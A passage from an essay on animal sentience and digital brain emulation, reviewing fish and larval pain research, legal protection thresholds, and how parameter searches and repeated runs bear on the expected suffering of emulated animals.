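The modern dispute began with experiments that Lynne Sneddon and her colleagues published in 2003. They injected acetic acid or bee venom into the lips of rainbow trout and compared these fish with trout that received salt water or were only handled. According to Elwood's *Potential Pain in Fish and Decapods*, the gill covers of all the fish beat faster, but the effect was stronger and lasted longer after acid or venom. Fish in these two groups also rocked from side to side on the gravel, and those given acid rubbed their lips against the gravel and the tank walls.

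Trout given acid or venom took almost three hours to start eating again, compared with about 80 minutes in the other groups. Their general swimming and use of a shelter did not change. In further experiments, morphine reduced the rubbing. Healthy trout keep away from an unfamiliar object, but trout given acid did not, and morphine partly restored their caution. This last result is the most interesting, because we would not expect a simple reflex in the lips to distract a fish from something else.

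Rose and colleagues raise several objections:

- Acid could have leaked from the lips into the gills and irritated them, which would explain the faster breathing. A dye in the injection would have revealed any leak.
- The trout received their injections under anaesthetic, and rocking could be a sign that they were still recovering their balance.
- Venom did not cause rubbing, although it should have if rubbing is a response to pain.
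- If the fish avoided food to protect sore lips, it is odd that they rubbed those lips on gravel.
- The published dose of morphine was 3,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Sneddon later corrected this to 300, which is still 150 times a typical dose for a small mammal.

Morphine also acts on the spinal cord and brainstem, so it can weaken a response to harm without relieving any feeling. This is the sceptics' most important point because better technique can't remove it. *A Novel Behavioral Fish Model of Nociception for Testing Analgesics* later found that stronger acid changed the activity of zebrafish more. Larger doses of morphine counteracted the change more fully, and naloxone, which blocks opioid receptors, cancelled morphine's effect. The drug was therefore working through the same kind of receptor as in humans and not merely poisoning the fish. But nociceptive pathways also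 contain opioid receptors, so the result doesn't settle whether the fish felt better.

In 2008, Newby and Stevens tried to repeat the trout experiment and got a different result. They injected acetic acid into trout of the same species and a similar size, but held the fish still instead of anaesthetising them. The gill covers again beat faster, and some fish briefly lost their balance. None rocked or rubbed, and they ate at the first opportunity, 15 minutes after the injection.

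Sneddon replied that her 2003 study used 0.1 per cent acid, whereas Newby and Stevens used 5 per cent, which would have destroyed the nerve endings. Rose and colleagues answered that her own group had used 2 per cent in other trout, and 5 per cent or more in carp and zebrafish. The zebrafish in the morphine experiment also responded to 5 and 10 per cent acid, which makes total destruction of the nerves less likely. But when Newby's team later injected goldfish with only 0.7 per cent acid, every fish rubbed against the aquarium wall. Most of them had no reason to be dizzy from anaesthetic, and morphine in the water changed how much they rubbed. Rubbing is therefore a real response in some fish under some conditions, but not a dependable sign of pain across species and methods.

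### Choosing a painkiller, and carrying on after surgery

In the most suggestive experiment, Sneddon let zebrafish choose between a bare chamber and one with gravel, a plant and a view of other fish. They preferred the furnished chamber, even when injected with acid. When she dissolved a painkiller in the water of the bare chamber, fish injected with acid spent more time there, while fish injected with salt water stayed in the furnished one. The injured fish gave up a place they normally preferred for one with the drug. This behavior is the eighth of Birch and colleagues' criteria, and there is almost no evidence of it in insects.

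A sceptic can explain the choice without pain. A fish might keep swimming while its nociceptors are active and slow down when a local anaesthetic blocks them, so it would stay longer in the treated water without preferring it. Researchers could exclude this by removing the drug and testing whether the fish had learned to return to the bare chamber. The result is also known mainly from Sneddon's own reviews, so it needs a full replication before it can count as strong evidence.

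Goldfish also seem to weigh safety against food. In 2008, Millsopp and Laming shocked goldfish in the part of the tank where the fish fed. The fish made fewer attempts to feed as the shocks grew stronger, and more when they had gone longer without food. Rose and colleagues do not accept this as evidence of pain, because they think a fish could balance hunger against harm unconsciously.

Their own evidence against fish pain comes from fish that behave normally after serious injury. Researchers implanted 12-millimetre electronic tags in young trout, gave them food half an hour later, and found that they ate within five minutes. Goldfish ate normally 15 minutes after skull surgery. Smallmouth bass with newly implanted transmitters went back to guarding their nests within minutes of release. Key adds that fish will swim steadily against a current after losing their tail fin, although rest would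 help the injury heal. A possible reason is that C fibres, which carry much of the lasting, burning pain in mammals, are rare in the bony fish that researchers have examined.

Abdominal surgery had more effect on koi carp. Afterwards they were less active, stayed lower in the water and fed less eagerly, but koi given the opioid butorphanol showed none of these changes. Rose and colleagues emphasise, however, that most of the untreated fish still ate within an hour.

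It can be consistent to dismiss rubbing as evidence of pain but accept normal feeding as evidence against it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 90 per cent of fish in pain stop eating, as do 60 per cent of fish that are only stressed. Someone who starts with a 50 per cent estimate that an injured fish is in pain should raise it only to 60 per cent if the fish stops eating, but lower it to 20 per cent if the fish keeps eating. This reasoning relies on the questionable assumption that pain nearly always stops an animal from eating. Rose and colleagues themselves stress that injury, pain and behaviour are only loosely linked in people, and they mention elk and elephant seals that keep fighting despite their wounds.

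The surgical evidence suggests that cuts trouble fish less than mammals. It is weaker evidence about whether fish ever feel pain, since the same animals respond strongly to some chemicals and shocks. The evidence that adult fish are sentient is stronger than sceptics allow, but it comes from a small number of experiments whose results depend heavily on the species and the procedure.

### What larvae do

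A fish starts to respond to harm before it has much of a brain. About 21 hours after fertilisation, zebrafish embryos twitch their tails when touched, although the forebrain does not yet have a distinct shape. A little later in development, a touch makes them swim, even if the connection between the brain and the spinal cord has been cut. An escape response in a larva is therefore no evidence of feeling unless the brain changes it in some way.

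By five days the brain is clearly involved. Wee and colleagues (2019) found that irritating chemicals activate neurons in the larva's hypothalamus that produce the neuromodulator oxytocin, and that these neurons help drive the vigorous tail movements the larva makes to escape. Larvae also avoid water that is too warm. Curtright and colleagues (2015) reported that mustard oil, which irritates the skin, makes them avoid heat more strongly. This resembles the sensitivity of injured flies and raises the same doubt about whether the animal feels the change.

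Most tests of chemicals measure only how much the larvae swim, which increases in some tests and decreases in others. In *Respiratory depression and analgesia by opioid drugs in freely behaving larval zebrafish*, larvae placed in formalin swam faster for the first three minutes. In *A vertebrate model to reveal neural substrates*, a study of anaesthesia, five-day-old larvae moved less in mustard oil, acid and alkali. The researchers wanted a clear response that an anaesthetic could abolish, so they switched to a weak electric shock and measured the burst of movement that followed. If faster and slower swimming can both count as signs of pain, researchers need to decide which to expect before running the experiment.

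In a 2017 study by Javier Lopez-Luna, Sneddon and others, five-day-old larvae became less active in 0.1 and 0.25 per cent acetic acid, but more active in 0.01 per cent acetic acid and in citric acid. Aspirin, lidocaine and morphine each prevented the drop in activity caused by 0.1 per cent acetic acid. Sedation does not easily explain this result, because a sedative would be expected to make a sluggish larva even slower. The researchers hoped that larvae could replace adult fish in pain research, partly because the law gives very young larvae less protection.

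The formalin result is easier to explain without pain. Fentanyl, a powerful opioid, slowed the larvae that were swimming fast, but the difference was only modestly significant (p = 0.037). The experiment compared larvae in plain water, formalin, and formalin with fentanyl. No group received fentanyl alone, so the comparison can't show whether the drug relieved pain or made the larvae drowsy.

Adult fish also react less to harmful stimuli when stressed, a response that is harder to treat as a reflex. *Stress-Induced Antinociception in Fish Reversed by Naloxone* reports that blocking their opioid receptors removes this effect. Lopez-Luna, Al-Jubouri and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of stress, fear and anxiety on the nociceptive responses*, looked for the same effect in five-day-old larvae. Before putting the larvae in 0.1 per cent acetic acid, they lifted some out of the water, exposed some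 to a chemical that signals a predator, and gave others caffeine to make them anxious.

Acid alone made the larvae slower and less active. It had no further effect on larvae that had first been kept out of the water or exposed to the alarm chemical. The researchers suggest that stress had switched on the larvae's own pain control. But both stressors had already slowed the larvae, so the acid may have had little activity left to reduce. Blocking the opioid receptors, as in the adult experiment, would help show which explanation is right.

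Valente and colleagues (2012) found that zebrafish began to learn reliably from punishment at about three weeks old and performed as well as adults at about six weeks. Other researchers have since trained younger larvae on simpler tasks, so a week-old larva can probably learn something, but not as readily as an adult fly.

The evidence for lasting internal states is better. Hungry larvae hunt more and take more risks than fed ones. In 2019, Andalman and colleagues gave larvae repeated, inescapable shocks. The larvae swam hard at first, then became passive as activity built up in the habenula. Ketamine, an anaesthetic that also relieves depression in people, reduced the passivity. This lasting change is better evidence of feeling than a burst of swimming, although it faces the same objection as the flies' lasting alarm.

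Recent work has improved painkillers for fish more than the measures of pain. *Advancing Zebrafish (Danio rerio) Welfare Using Immersion Analgesics*, a 2025 review, found 49 studies of pain relief in fish since 2002. It uses swimming speed to compare painkillers that researchers can dissolve in the zebrafish's water. Such tests can identify a useful drug, but they can't show whether it relieves suffering.

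The eight criteria make the gap between larvae and older fish easier to see. The table gives a rough interpretation of the evidence above, not published scores.

| Criterion | Older fish | Larvae about a week old |
|---|---|---|
| Nociceptors | Yes | Yes |
| Integrative brain regions | Yes | Yes, but the forebrain is immature |
| Integrated nociception | Probably | Probably |
| Analgesia | Yes | Yes, with few measures besides swimming |
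| Motivational trade-offs | Some evidence in goldfish | Little evidence |
| Flexible self-protection | Disputed | Little evidence |
| Associative learning | Yes | Some evidence |
| Analgesia preference | One experiment in zebrafish | Little evidence |

### From the fly to the larval fish

The behavioural evidence for sentience is weaker in the larva than in the adult fly. Flies and their relatives meet six of the eight criteria with high confidence or better, while a week-old larva probably meets three or four. Some of this difference comes from what researchers have chosen to study, since much larval work aims to screen drugs. Some of it is also real, because the larva is still developing and does fewer things.

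The anatomical case for sentience is stronger for the zebrafish larva than for the fly. The larva has a vertebrate midbrain, while the fly has at most the equivalent that Klein and Barron propose. Anyone who accepts Merker's theory but doubts the comparison with insects should therefore consider the fish more likely to be sentient. The cortex argument counts against both animals and gives little reason to rank one above the other.

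The three theories used earlier to estimate the fly's probability of sentience can be applied to the larva. These percentages are again illustrative judgements.

| What sentience requires | Adult fly | Larva, low estimate | Larva, high estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nociception and simple learning | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| A unified model of the animal in its surroundings | 70% | 40% | 80% |
| A cortex, higher-order thoughts or something similar | 5% | 2% | 5% |

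The low estimate assumes that a larva's brain may be too immature to combine its senses and needs into one model. With the sceptic's weights for the three theories, the larva's probability of sentience is 7 to 13 per cent and the fly's is 12 per cent. With the more sympathetic weights, the larva's is 37 to 60 per cent and the fly's is 55 per cent. If the sympathetic person doubted that insect brains do what a midbrain does, and cut the fly's 70 per cent to 20, the fly's total would fall to about 30 per cent, half the larva's high estimate.

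The probability of sentience could therefore halve or double between the adult fly and the week-old fish, and we can't tell which from present evidence. Neuron counts don't help either, because the larva has slightly fewer neurons than the fly. There may be good technical reasons to emulate flies before larval fish, but we can't claim that this order starts with the animal less likely to suffer. The probability increases more clearly between the larva and the adult fish.

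## Emulating young animals before adults

Researchers can also emulate young animals before adults, such as a fly larva before an adult fly or a newborn mouse before a grown one. An immature brain may be less likely to be sentient, which lowers *p*, or may have a narrower range of feeling, which lowers *w*. If either is true, mistakes with a young animal cause less expected suffering than the same mistakes with an adult. This welfare argument is inferred from research on living animals, because modellers choose young animals for other reasons.

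### Why larvae already come first

A larva has a complete working brain at a fraction of the adult size. Winding, Pedigo and colleagues (2023), in *The connectome of an insect brain*, mapped the brain of a fruit fly larva in its first instar, the stage between hatching and the first moult. The map contains 3,016 neurons and about 548,000 synapses, while the adult fly's brain has 46 times as many neurons. They chose the larva because they could photograph and trace a brain that small in a reasonable time. It also behaves in complex ways, forming long-term memories and choosing between actions. As the larva grows, each neuron keeps receiving about the same share of its synapses from the same partners, so the map remains useful for older larvae.

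Researchers mapping other animals have also chosen larvae. They have traced the central nervous system of a sea squirt tadpole, and *Whole-body connectome of a segmented annelid larva* (Verasztó, Jasek and colleagues, 2025) maps a young marine worm.

In 2021, Witvliet and colleagues published the connectomes of eight genetically identical *C. elegans* worms aged from hatching to adulthood, as *Modeling the Evolution of Biological Neural Networks Based on Caenorhabditis elegans Connectomes* recounts. The brain keeps its overall layout as the worm grows, but gains new connections and strengthens old ones. The central circuits for making decisions stay much the same, while the pathways from the senses and to the muscles change considerably. Starting with a newly hatched worm saves a modeller little work, because it already has about 220 of the 300 neurons it will have as an adult.

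### Fly larvae

When something hot touches a fly larva or a parasitic wasp tries to lay an egg in it, the larva rolls sideways like a corkscrew, which is faster than crawling. Rolling may need little help from the brain, even though it looks like distress. Signals from the larva's nociceptors can reach the neurons that trigger rolling through the nerve cord alone, though another route passes through the brain. In 2015, Ohyama and colleagues found that larvae were more likely to roll if a vibration accompanied the nociceptor signals. The response therefore combines two senses, which a simple circuit could do without any feeling.

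The wiring of the larva's learning centre is better evidence. Some of its neurons, most of which release dopamine, signal that something good or bad has happened. Others carry what the larva has learned about a smell. Winding and colleagues describe further neurons that combine this learned value with the larva's inborn likes and dislikes, and one pair of them can steer it towards or away from a smell. A larva can therefore flexibly treat things as good or bad for it, though this doesn't establish that they feel good or bad to the larva.

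The fruit fly larva lacks a working central complex, which develops fully only in the adult. Klein and Barron rely on this structure when they argue that insects have experiences, so their argument supports sentience in adult flies better than in larvae. The table applies the three theories used earlier for the adult fly, and the percentages are again illustrative judgements.

| What sentience requires | Adult fly | Fly larva |
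|---|---|---|
| Nociception and simple learning | 90% | 90% |
| A unified model of the animal in its surroundings | 70% | 30% |
| A cortex, higher-order thoughts or something similar | 5% | 2% |
| **Overall, with the sceptic's weights** | 12% | 6% |
| **Overall, with the more sympathetic weights** | 55% | 34% |

On these figures, the larva is about half to three-fifths as likely to be sentient as the adult. The difference favours starting with larvae, but it is small compared with the uncertainty about whether flies of any age are sentient.

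### Newborn rodents

Rats and mice are born blind, hairless and barely able to walk, yet they react more strongly than adults to some kinds of harm. Maria Fitzgerald of University College London and other physiologists have found that a newborn rat pulls its paw away from a weaker stimulus than an adult does, moves more of its body and keeps moving for longer. Nerve fibres from the brainstem can dampen signals of injury in an adult's spinal cord. This control is weak in pups until about the third week, and before then the same fibres may amplify the signals.

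Pups also aim their movements badly. If something heats one side of a newborn rat's tail, the rat often swings its tail towards the heat. Its aim improves over the first three weeks, partly because the pup's own twitches make its skin touch its surroundings, and the resulting touch signals adjust the circuit that controls the movement.

The spinal cord produces most of these movements, so stronger reflexes don't necessarily mean stronger pain. In 2009, Diesch and colleagues clamped the tails of lightly anaesthetised rat pups while recording their brains' electrical activity. Older pups showed a clear response, but pups less than a week old didn't. Nerve injuries that make adult rats sensitive to light touch for months also have little immediate effect on young pups. A week-old rat is therefore probably less likely than an adult to feel pain. But if it does feel pain, it is less able to dampen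 it, so we can't assume that *w* is lower.

A faithful model of a newborn rat would reproduce this lack of control. A model without a body would also lack the touch signals that normally correct the reflexes.

### Mammalian fetuses

The best case for emulating the young first comes from mammals before birth. Mellor, a physiologist at Massey University, argues that fetuses remain unconscious even when their brains are well developed. In *Survey of Veterinarians Using a Novel Physical Compression Squeeze Procedure*, he lists at least nine influences in the womb that suppress the cortex, including warmth, buoyancy and several chemicals. One especially powerful chemical, adenosine, can switch off the cortex's electrical activity within minutes when a fetus runs short of oxygen, which greatly reduces the oxygen it needs. On this view, consciousness begins after birth, once breathing has supplied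 enough oxygen to lift the suppression.

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assessed the evidence on fetal pain in cattle, pigs, sheep, goats and horses. *Animal welfare aspects in respect of the slaughter or killing of pregnant livestock animals* (More, Bicout and colleagues, 2017) concluded that fetuses in the last third of development very probably have the structures needed for pain (90–100 per cent). But it considered it likely that the state of the fetal brain prevents conscious perception (66–99 per cent), leaving a 1–33 per cent chance that it doesn't. These wide ranges represent verbal ratings such as "unlikely", not precise measurements.

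Other researchers reject the idea that fetuses are always unconscious. *Fetal Pain*, a review, cites work by Bellieni and colleagues in which human fetuses were awake for about 9 to 21 per cent of the time in the final weeks of pregnancy. *The fetal pain paradox* calls the suppression hypothesis discredited, arguing that the chemicals sedate only when injected in large doses and that fetuses respond to events outside the womb. The point about doses is a serious objection, but the responses are weaker evidence, since a sleeping person can also react to a noise. Newborns can recognise flavours and sounds from before birth, but *Preparing for Life After Birth* argues that such learning doesn't require consciousness.

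Even if Mellor is right about fetuses, an emulated fetus might be conscious. According to More and colleagues, adenosine comes mainly from the placenta and breaks down within seconds. A map of the fetus's brain would show neither the placenta nor the adenosine, so a model built from it could behave like a late fetal brain without the suppression, which on Mellor's view is roughly the condition of a newborn. The formula for expected suffering leaves out this risk. Programmers could reduce it by adding the suppression to the model, if they knew how strong to make it.

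The EFSA figures also can't simply be applied to mice, because mice are born at a much earlier stage of brain development than lambs and calves, which can stand soon after birth.

### Legal age thresholds

The European Union's *Directive 2010/63/EU* (2010) protects mammalian fetuses from the last third of their normal development and the larvae of other vertebrates once they feed independently. It also covers younger animals if researchers intend to let them live past these stages and the procedure is likely to cause them pain or lasting harm afterwards.

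| Animal | When protection or counting begins |
|---|---|
| Mammals (EU) | Last third of fetal development |
| Zebrafish (EU) | Independent feeding, about 5 dpf at 28 °C |
| Octopuses and squid (EU) | Immediately after hatching |
| Zebrafish (US National Institutes of Health) | After 3 dpf |
| Flies and worms (EU) | Never |

The directive's stated reason for the fetal threshold is scientific evidence that fetuses in the last third of gestation are at greater risk of pain and distress, which may also harm their later development. This follows advice from EFSA in 2005, which added that protection could start earlier if scientists proved that younger fetuses feel pain. *Newcastle consensus meeting on carbon dioxide euthanasia of laboratory animals* reports that the Royal Society complained that the 2005 report neglected objective data in places. EFSA was more doubtful about fetal consciousness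 in its 2017 opinion, but protecting fetuses can still be reasonable if there is up to a one in three chance that they feel pain.

The directive gives no reason for the feeding threshold. *Zebrafish embryos as an alternative to animal experiments* (Strähle et al., 2012) reports that authorities interpreted the threshold in very different ways, and proposes setting it at 120 hours for zebrafish. By then a larva has used up much of its yolk, swims more, and can usually hunt for food. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2020/569* (2020) adopts the same age for the European Commission's annual statistics. Hunting requires an animal to make decisions, so the threshold may be connected with sentience, but nobody has shown that a larva begins to feel on its fifth day.

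Practical concerns have also influenced where regulators draw the line. EARA, a group that defends animal research, reports that the Commission considered lowering the zebrafish threshold to 72 hours, which would have brought millions more larvae under the rules. The Commission dropped the idea after EARA and zebrafish researchers disputed its scientific basis. Under guidance from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH, 2026), larvae already count as animals after three days. When the EU was drafting its directive, the UK's Animal Procedures Committee advised that regulating research on invertebrate larvae "may be unrealistic at present".

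The zebrafish used in whole-brain research are 5 to 7 days post-fertilisation, which is at or just past the EU threshold. A modeller could stay below the threshold by copying a four-day-old fish, but this would probably make little difference to its chance of being sentient.

### Models that never grow up

These rules assume that an unprotected larva will soon either die or grow into a protected animal. An emulated larva may do neither, because modellers usually copy an animal at a single age. Unless the emulation includes growth, the copy stays at that age for as long as it runs.

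Permanent immaturity is an advantage if the young animal can't suffer, because the model never reaches an age at which it can, but a disadvantage if immaturity is itself unpleasant. A living rat has poor control over pain signals for about three weeks. A newborn rat model run for a year of simulated time would spend about 17 times as long in that state. Few living animals stay immature for so much longer than usual. Starving or crowded worms can stop developing for months, but they do so as a special larva that doesn't feed and is adapted to waiting.

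A model with growth has the opposite problem, because it starts as a larva and becomes an adult. Suppose an emulated fly spends 5 days as a larva, 4 as a pupa and 30 as an adult. Suppose also that an hour as a larva involves a quarter of the expected suffering of an adult hour, and an hour as a pupa involves none. Measured in adult days, the larval stage contributes 1.25 and the adult stage 30. Anyone who counted this as a larval run would underestimate its expected suffering by a factor of 25. Researchers could avoid most of that suffering by stopping the run before the larva became a pupa.

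Simulating growth would also create new kinds of error. *Raising the Connectome* (Alicea, 2020) describes how the worm's neurons take on their identities and connect as it develops, and a model with growth would have to reproduce these steps. A small mistake early on could produce an adult brain unlike any that has existed in nature. Researchers would still be strongly tempted to try, because a reliable model of growth could save them from having to map the adult.

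### What a larva can teach about an adult

Emulating larvae first helps only if it prevents errors in emulating adults. Fruit flies are a difficult case because they rebuild much of their brain during metamorphosis. Some larval neurons die, others grow new branches and join different circuits, and many of the adult's neurons are new. Winding and colleagues note that the larva already carries undifferentiated cells that will become adult neurons.

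In 2023, Truman and colleagues followed 28 of the 32 main input and output neurons of the larva's learning centre through metamorphosis. None of the connections between these inputs and outputs survived. Settings a modeller had tuned for this part of the larva would therefore be of little use in the adult, even where the same cells remained.

Other lessons should last longer. The larva and the adult have the same genes, and their main brain structures correspond. If modellers learned from larvae how a dopamine neuron changes the synapses around it, they could test the same rule in adults. General software would carry over too. *A Complex Network-Based Approach for Detecting and Characterizing Power Neurons in Drosophila* notes that having both connectomes lets researchers compare the two stages precisely, which would help them identify what changes.

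The number of adult runs that larval work must prevent to reduce total suffering depends mostly on how intensely larvae suffer compared with adults. If both suffer equally intensely when sentient, and their runs are otherwise alike, the earlier estimates imply that 1,000 larval runs must prevent more than about 460 to 620 adult runs. This seems a lot to expect when so much of the larva's wiring disappears. If intensity is proportional to the number of neurons, the larval runs need to prevent only about 10 to 13 adult runs, which general improvements in software might achieve.

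Mammals don't go through metamorphosis, so lessons from a mouse pup should apply to an adult mouse better than lessons from a fly larva apply to an adult fly. But a newborn mouse already has most of its cortical neurons, so starting with the pup would save much less computing power than starting with the larva. A newborn mouse also does very little, so researchers would have less behaviour to check their model against.

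## How many runs each stage takes and whether copies count

The expected suffering of a stage grows with the number of runs, *N*, and with the time a model would experience in each run, *t*. Developers run a model many times while they look for settings that work, and other people may keep running it for years. Some of these runs are exact copies, and philosophers disagree about whether copies add to the total suffering.

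### Why a wiring map leaves so much to search for

A connectome doesn't include the strength of each synapse or how readily each neuron fires, so modellers have to guess these values, run the model, compare its output with recordings and try again. A parameter sweep tests many combinations of values systematically.

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) ran one of the best-known sweeps on a circuit that helps move a lobster's stomach. Its neurons fire in three groups, one after another, in a pattern called the pyloric rhythm. The researchers reduced the circuit to three model neurons joined by seven synapses. They prepared five or six versions of each neuron and five or six strengths for each synapse, then ran every combination. Six of these ten choices had five options and four had six, which made 5⁶ × 6⁴, or 20,250,000, circuits.

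About 20 per cent of the circuits fired in the right order. The researchers then compared 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst, with recordings from 99 lobsters. Only 452,516 circuits, or 2.2 per cent, fell within the lobsters' range on all 15. These circuits varied widely. Six of the seven synapses could take any strength in the tested range, from zero to very strong, and still belong to a circuit with a normal rhythm.

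Calabrese (2018), in *Inconvenient Truth to Principle of Neuroscience*, calls the finding a "now broadly accepted principle". The circuits in a newer collection of pyloric models, from *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, also behave alike, although 7 of their 15 parameters vary across more than 94 per cent of the allowed range. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, question whether databases of models can show that real nervous systems vary this much. That is a reasonable doubt about lobsters, but if many settings fit the recordings, a modeller still has to search through them, whether or not living animals use them all.

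A good match also leaves it unclear which model is right. Two fly models could have the same normal activity but respond differently to an injury, so one might suffer when the other would not. Prinz and colleagues suggest that requiring a circuit to work under the influence of neuromodulators could rule out more settings. Zanichelli and colleagues want experiments that disturb chosen neurons in living animals, because passive recordings are often not enough. Either kind of data would reduce the number of emulated animals that modellers run and discard, but collecting it would require more experiments on living animals.

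### How many runs different searches need

Trying every combination quickly becomes impossible. In *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics*, Gonçalves, Lueckmann and colleagues (2020) studied the same circuit with 31 unmeasured quantities. With five values for each, a full sweep would take 4.65 × 10²¹ runs. They instead ran 18.5 million combinations chosen at random. All three neurons fired in bursts in 174,000 of these runs, fewer than 1 per cent. The researchers used those runs to train an artificial neural network, which estimated the settings that would reproduce a recording from a real crab.

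Other methods use the results of earlier runs to choose the settings for later ones. A genetic algorithm tests a batch of settings, keeps the best, and mixes and alters them to make the next batch. Gradient descent calculates how a small change in each setting would affect the model's error, then adjusts all the settings at once to reduce that error.

In *Jaxley*, Deistler, Kadhim and colleagues (2025) compared gradient descent with a genetic algorithm on a detailed model of one neuron with 19 unknown settings. Gradient descent typically found a good match in nine steps. The genetic algorithm needed a similar number of rounds, with ten runs in each. With 1,390 settings, gradient descent succeeded within 100 steps, while the genetic algorithm's error was still about 100 times higher after 500 rounds.

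| Search method | Model | Unknown settings | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every combination of five values | Crab circuit | 31 | 4.65 × 10²¹ (never attempted) |
| Random sampling and a neural network | Crab circuit | 31 | 18.5 million |
| Genetic algorithm (Gonçalves and colleagues) | One neuron | 8 | 100,000 |
| Genetic algorithm (Deistler and colleagues) | One neuron | 19 | About 90 |
| Gradient descent | One neuron | 19 | About 9 |

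The run counts in the table are not directly comparable. Gonçalves and colleagues wanted to find all the settings that fit the circuit's rhythm, which takes far more runs than finding one. They fixed the number of genetic algorithm runs at 100,000 in advance, so the algorithm may have needed fewer. *Evolutionary algorithms as an alternative to backpropagation for supervised training* (2023) reports that evolutionary methods can match or beat gradient descent on some neuron equations that are hard to solve numerically, although they tend to need many samples.

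The choice of method can matter far more in a network. Deistler and colleagues built one with 2,000 detailed neurons and 3.2 million adjustable settings. Their software took 144 seconds to calculate how every setting affected a run that simulated a fifth of a second. Testing each setting separately would have taken 3.2 million runs and more than two years of computing. Those runs would have added up to about a week of simulated time.

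Each step of gradient descent, however, takes 3 to 20 times as much computing as an ordinary run. To save memory, the software also discards parts of the simulation and recomputes them when it needs them. A sentient model might therefore go through the same moment more than once in a single step, so counting steps could underestimate how much it experiences.

More efficient searches may also lead people to search more. When Deistler and colleagues fitted their model to recordings from real neurons, ten attempts of ten steps each gave only a rough match. They then ran 1,000 attempts in parallel and got a much better match.

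Sharing results is a more dependable way to reduce the number of runs. Gonçalves and colleagues ran a general model of an ion channel a million times and trained a neural network on the results. The network could fit 350 published channel models in a few seconds, without a new search for each. Laboratories that shared their runs of a fly model could similarly avoid repeating one another's failures.

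The number of unknown settings also depends on how much detail modellers include. Shiu's simplified fly model had only one. A more faithful model would probably take many more runs, and each run might be more likely to be sentient.

### From runs to animal-time

In the lobster sweep, each run began with three seconds for the circuit to settle. The program then continued one second at a time until it could classify the rhythm. Prinz and colleagues don't give a total, but each run lasted at least four seconds, so the whole sweep simulated at least 81 million seconds of activity, or about 2.6 years. The 18.5 million runs of the crab circuit lasted ten seconds each, which comes to about 5.9 years.

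The 2.6 years are simulated time for a three-neuron circuit, not an animal. If a fly project made as many four-second runs with a whole-brain model, the total would equal the adult lives of about 31 flies, at 30 days each. A single laboratory vial can hold that many. If the virtual flies were no worse off than living ones, any suffering in those twenty million runs would be tiny compared with what already happens in fly laboratories. Just 10,000 runs of one hour each would involve nearly half as much fly time as the whole sweep.

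Nobody appears to have published the total number of runs for a whole worm, fly or mouse-cortex project. Papers tend to describe the runs behind their results and leave out those that the researchers discarded during development. Some use a different measure. *Efficient optimization of ODE neuron models using gradient descent* (2024), for example, compares its method with a genetic algorithm by computing time, and reports fits that took 3 to 8 hours on one graphics processor.

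The total simulated time for Shiu's fly model might be small. If each of its 164 experimental tests took 30 one-second runs, the tests would add up to 82 minutes of fly time. If the researchers had also discarded a thousand times as many runs, the total would be about 57 days, or two adult fly lives. These run counts are invented, but even high guesses give modest totals as long as the runs are short.

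Large models accumulate experience slowly because current hardware runs them slower than real time. At the speed of the Fudan model, a year of computing would produce only 73 hours of simulated time. Bostrom and Shulman propose that only the simulated time matters, because the same computation produces the same experience however fast it runs. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* treats it as an open question whether the duration of a good or bad experience should be measured by the clock or by how long it seems to the subject. If clock time is the right measure, the model's experience would count for a full year, and slow emulations of large brains would be much worse than the formula for expected suffering implies.

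### Runs after a model works

A successful model may run far more often than the failures that led to it. *You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?*, a blog post by a hobbyist with no training in neuroscience, describes an attempt to reproduce part of Eon's virtual fly on a laptop by combining publicly available brain code with the NeuroMechFly body. After about three days, the fly shuffled forwards for five seconds and turned slightly to the left.

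The fly walked because the program directly stimulated P9, a neuron that triggers walking, though the author at first thought the fly was choosing to walk towards sugar. When the author then tried to make it groom, its front legs moved in the wrong directions, and the author kept adjusting the program and rerunning it. Simulating five seconds took at least ten minutes of computing, so a year of continuous running would add at most 73 hours of fly experience.

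The hobbyist's fly is very unlikely to be sentient, but the story undermines the premise that errors are most common in the earliest runs. When anyone can download a model, each new user can introduce errors long after the original developers have fixed theirs. Nobody is likely to use these later errors to improve a mouse emulation, so they add suffering without preventing any.

Researchers and companies would also have reasons to run a working model many times, for example to test treatments. Suppose a company tested 10,000 drugs on an emulated fly in chronic pain, with 20 one-minute runs for each drug. The runs would total about 3,300 hours, much less than the lobster sweep's 22,500. But the company would have put the fly in pain deliberately, so the fly could suffer for nearly all of that time.

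Popular entertainment could involve far more running time. If 100,000 people each spent 20 hours playing a game that contained one emulated fly, the fly would run for two million hours in total, about 90 times as long as the whole sweep. Classroom use would probably fall in between, since a student might run a model for only a few minutes.

Bostrom and Shulman say that nobody should create suffering digital minds for entertainment. They would allow a contented digital actor to play a character in pain, as a human actor does, as long as the performance didn't create another mind that suffered. They would also accept characters that only imitate suffering. They add that some limited harms might be acceptable if it would be permissible to treat animals the same way. But they expect fewer such exceptions for digital minds, because developers may be able to achieve the same goals without suffering.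 A game designer who wanted a lifelike fly could usually use a few simple rules instead of a brain model.

The comparison between research plans should include these later runs. If they would not have happened without the fly stage, they add to its expected suffering, even if the developers themselves caused little. A fly project with a small, careful search could therefore still fail the break-even condition after its code became public.

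### Whether identical runs add up

The totals so far assume that a second run counts as much as the first. Bostrom and Shulman support this assumption. They propose, tentatively as with all their propositions, that two runs of the same program produce "twice as much" conscious experience as one, other things being equal. The extra experience would feel exactly the same as the original.

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, gives the fullest argument for this view. He asks whether two brains in exactly the same conscious state have two experiences or one. He calls the first answer Duplication and the second Unification, and offers three reasons to accept Duplication:

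- **Ethics.** Suppose someone is about to copy a brain that is in severe pain. If Unification is true, the copy adds no pain, so there is no objection on grounds of suffering. Bostrom finds it implausible that torturing someone would be less wrong because an identical brain happened to exist elsewhere.
- **An infinite universe.** If the universe is infinite, as he thinks likely, every possible human brain state probably already exists somewhere. On Unification, nobody could then cause any new pain or pleasure.
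- **Evidence.** In such a universe, some observers measure everything wrongly. People can still trust their measurements because accurate observations are much more common than mistaken ones. If identical experiences counted only once, this difference in frequency would disappear.

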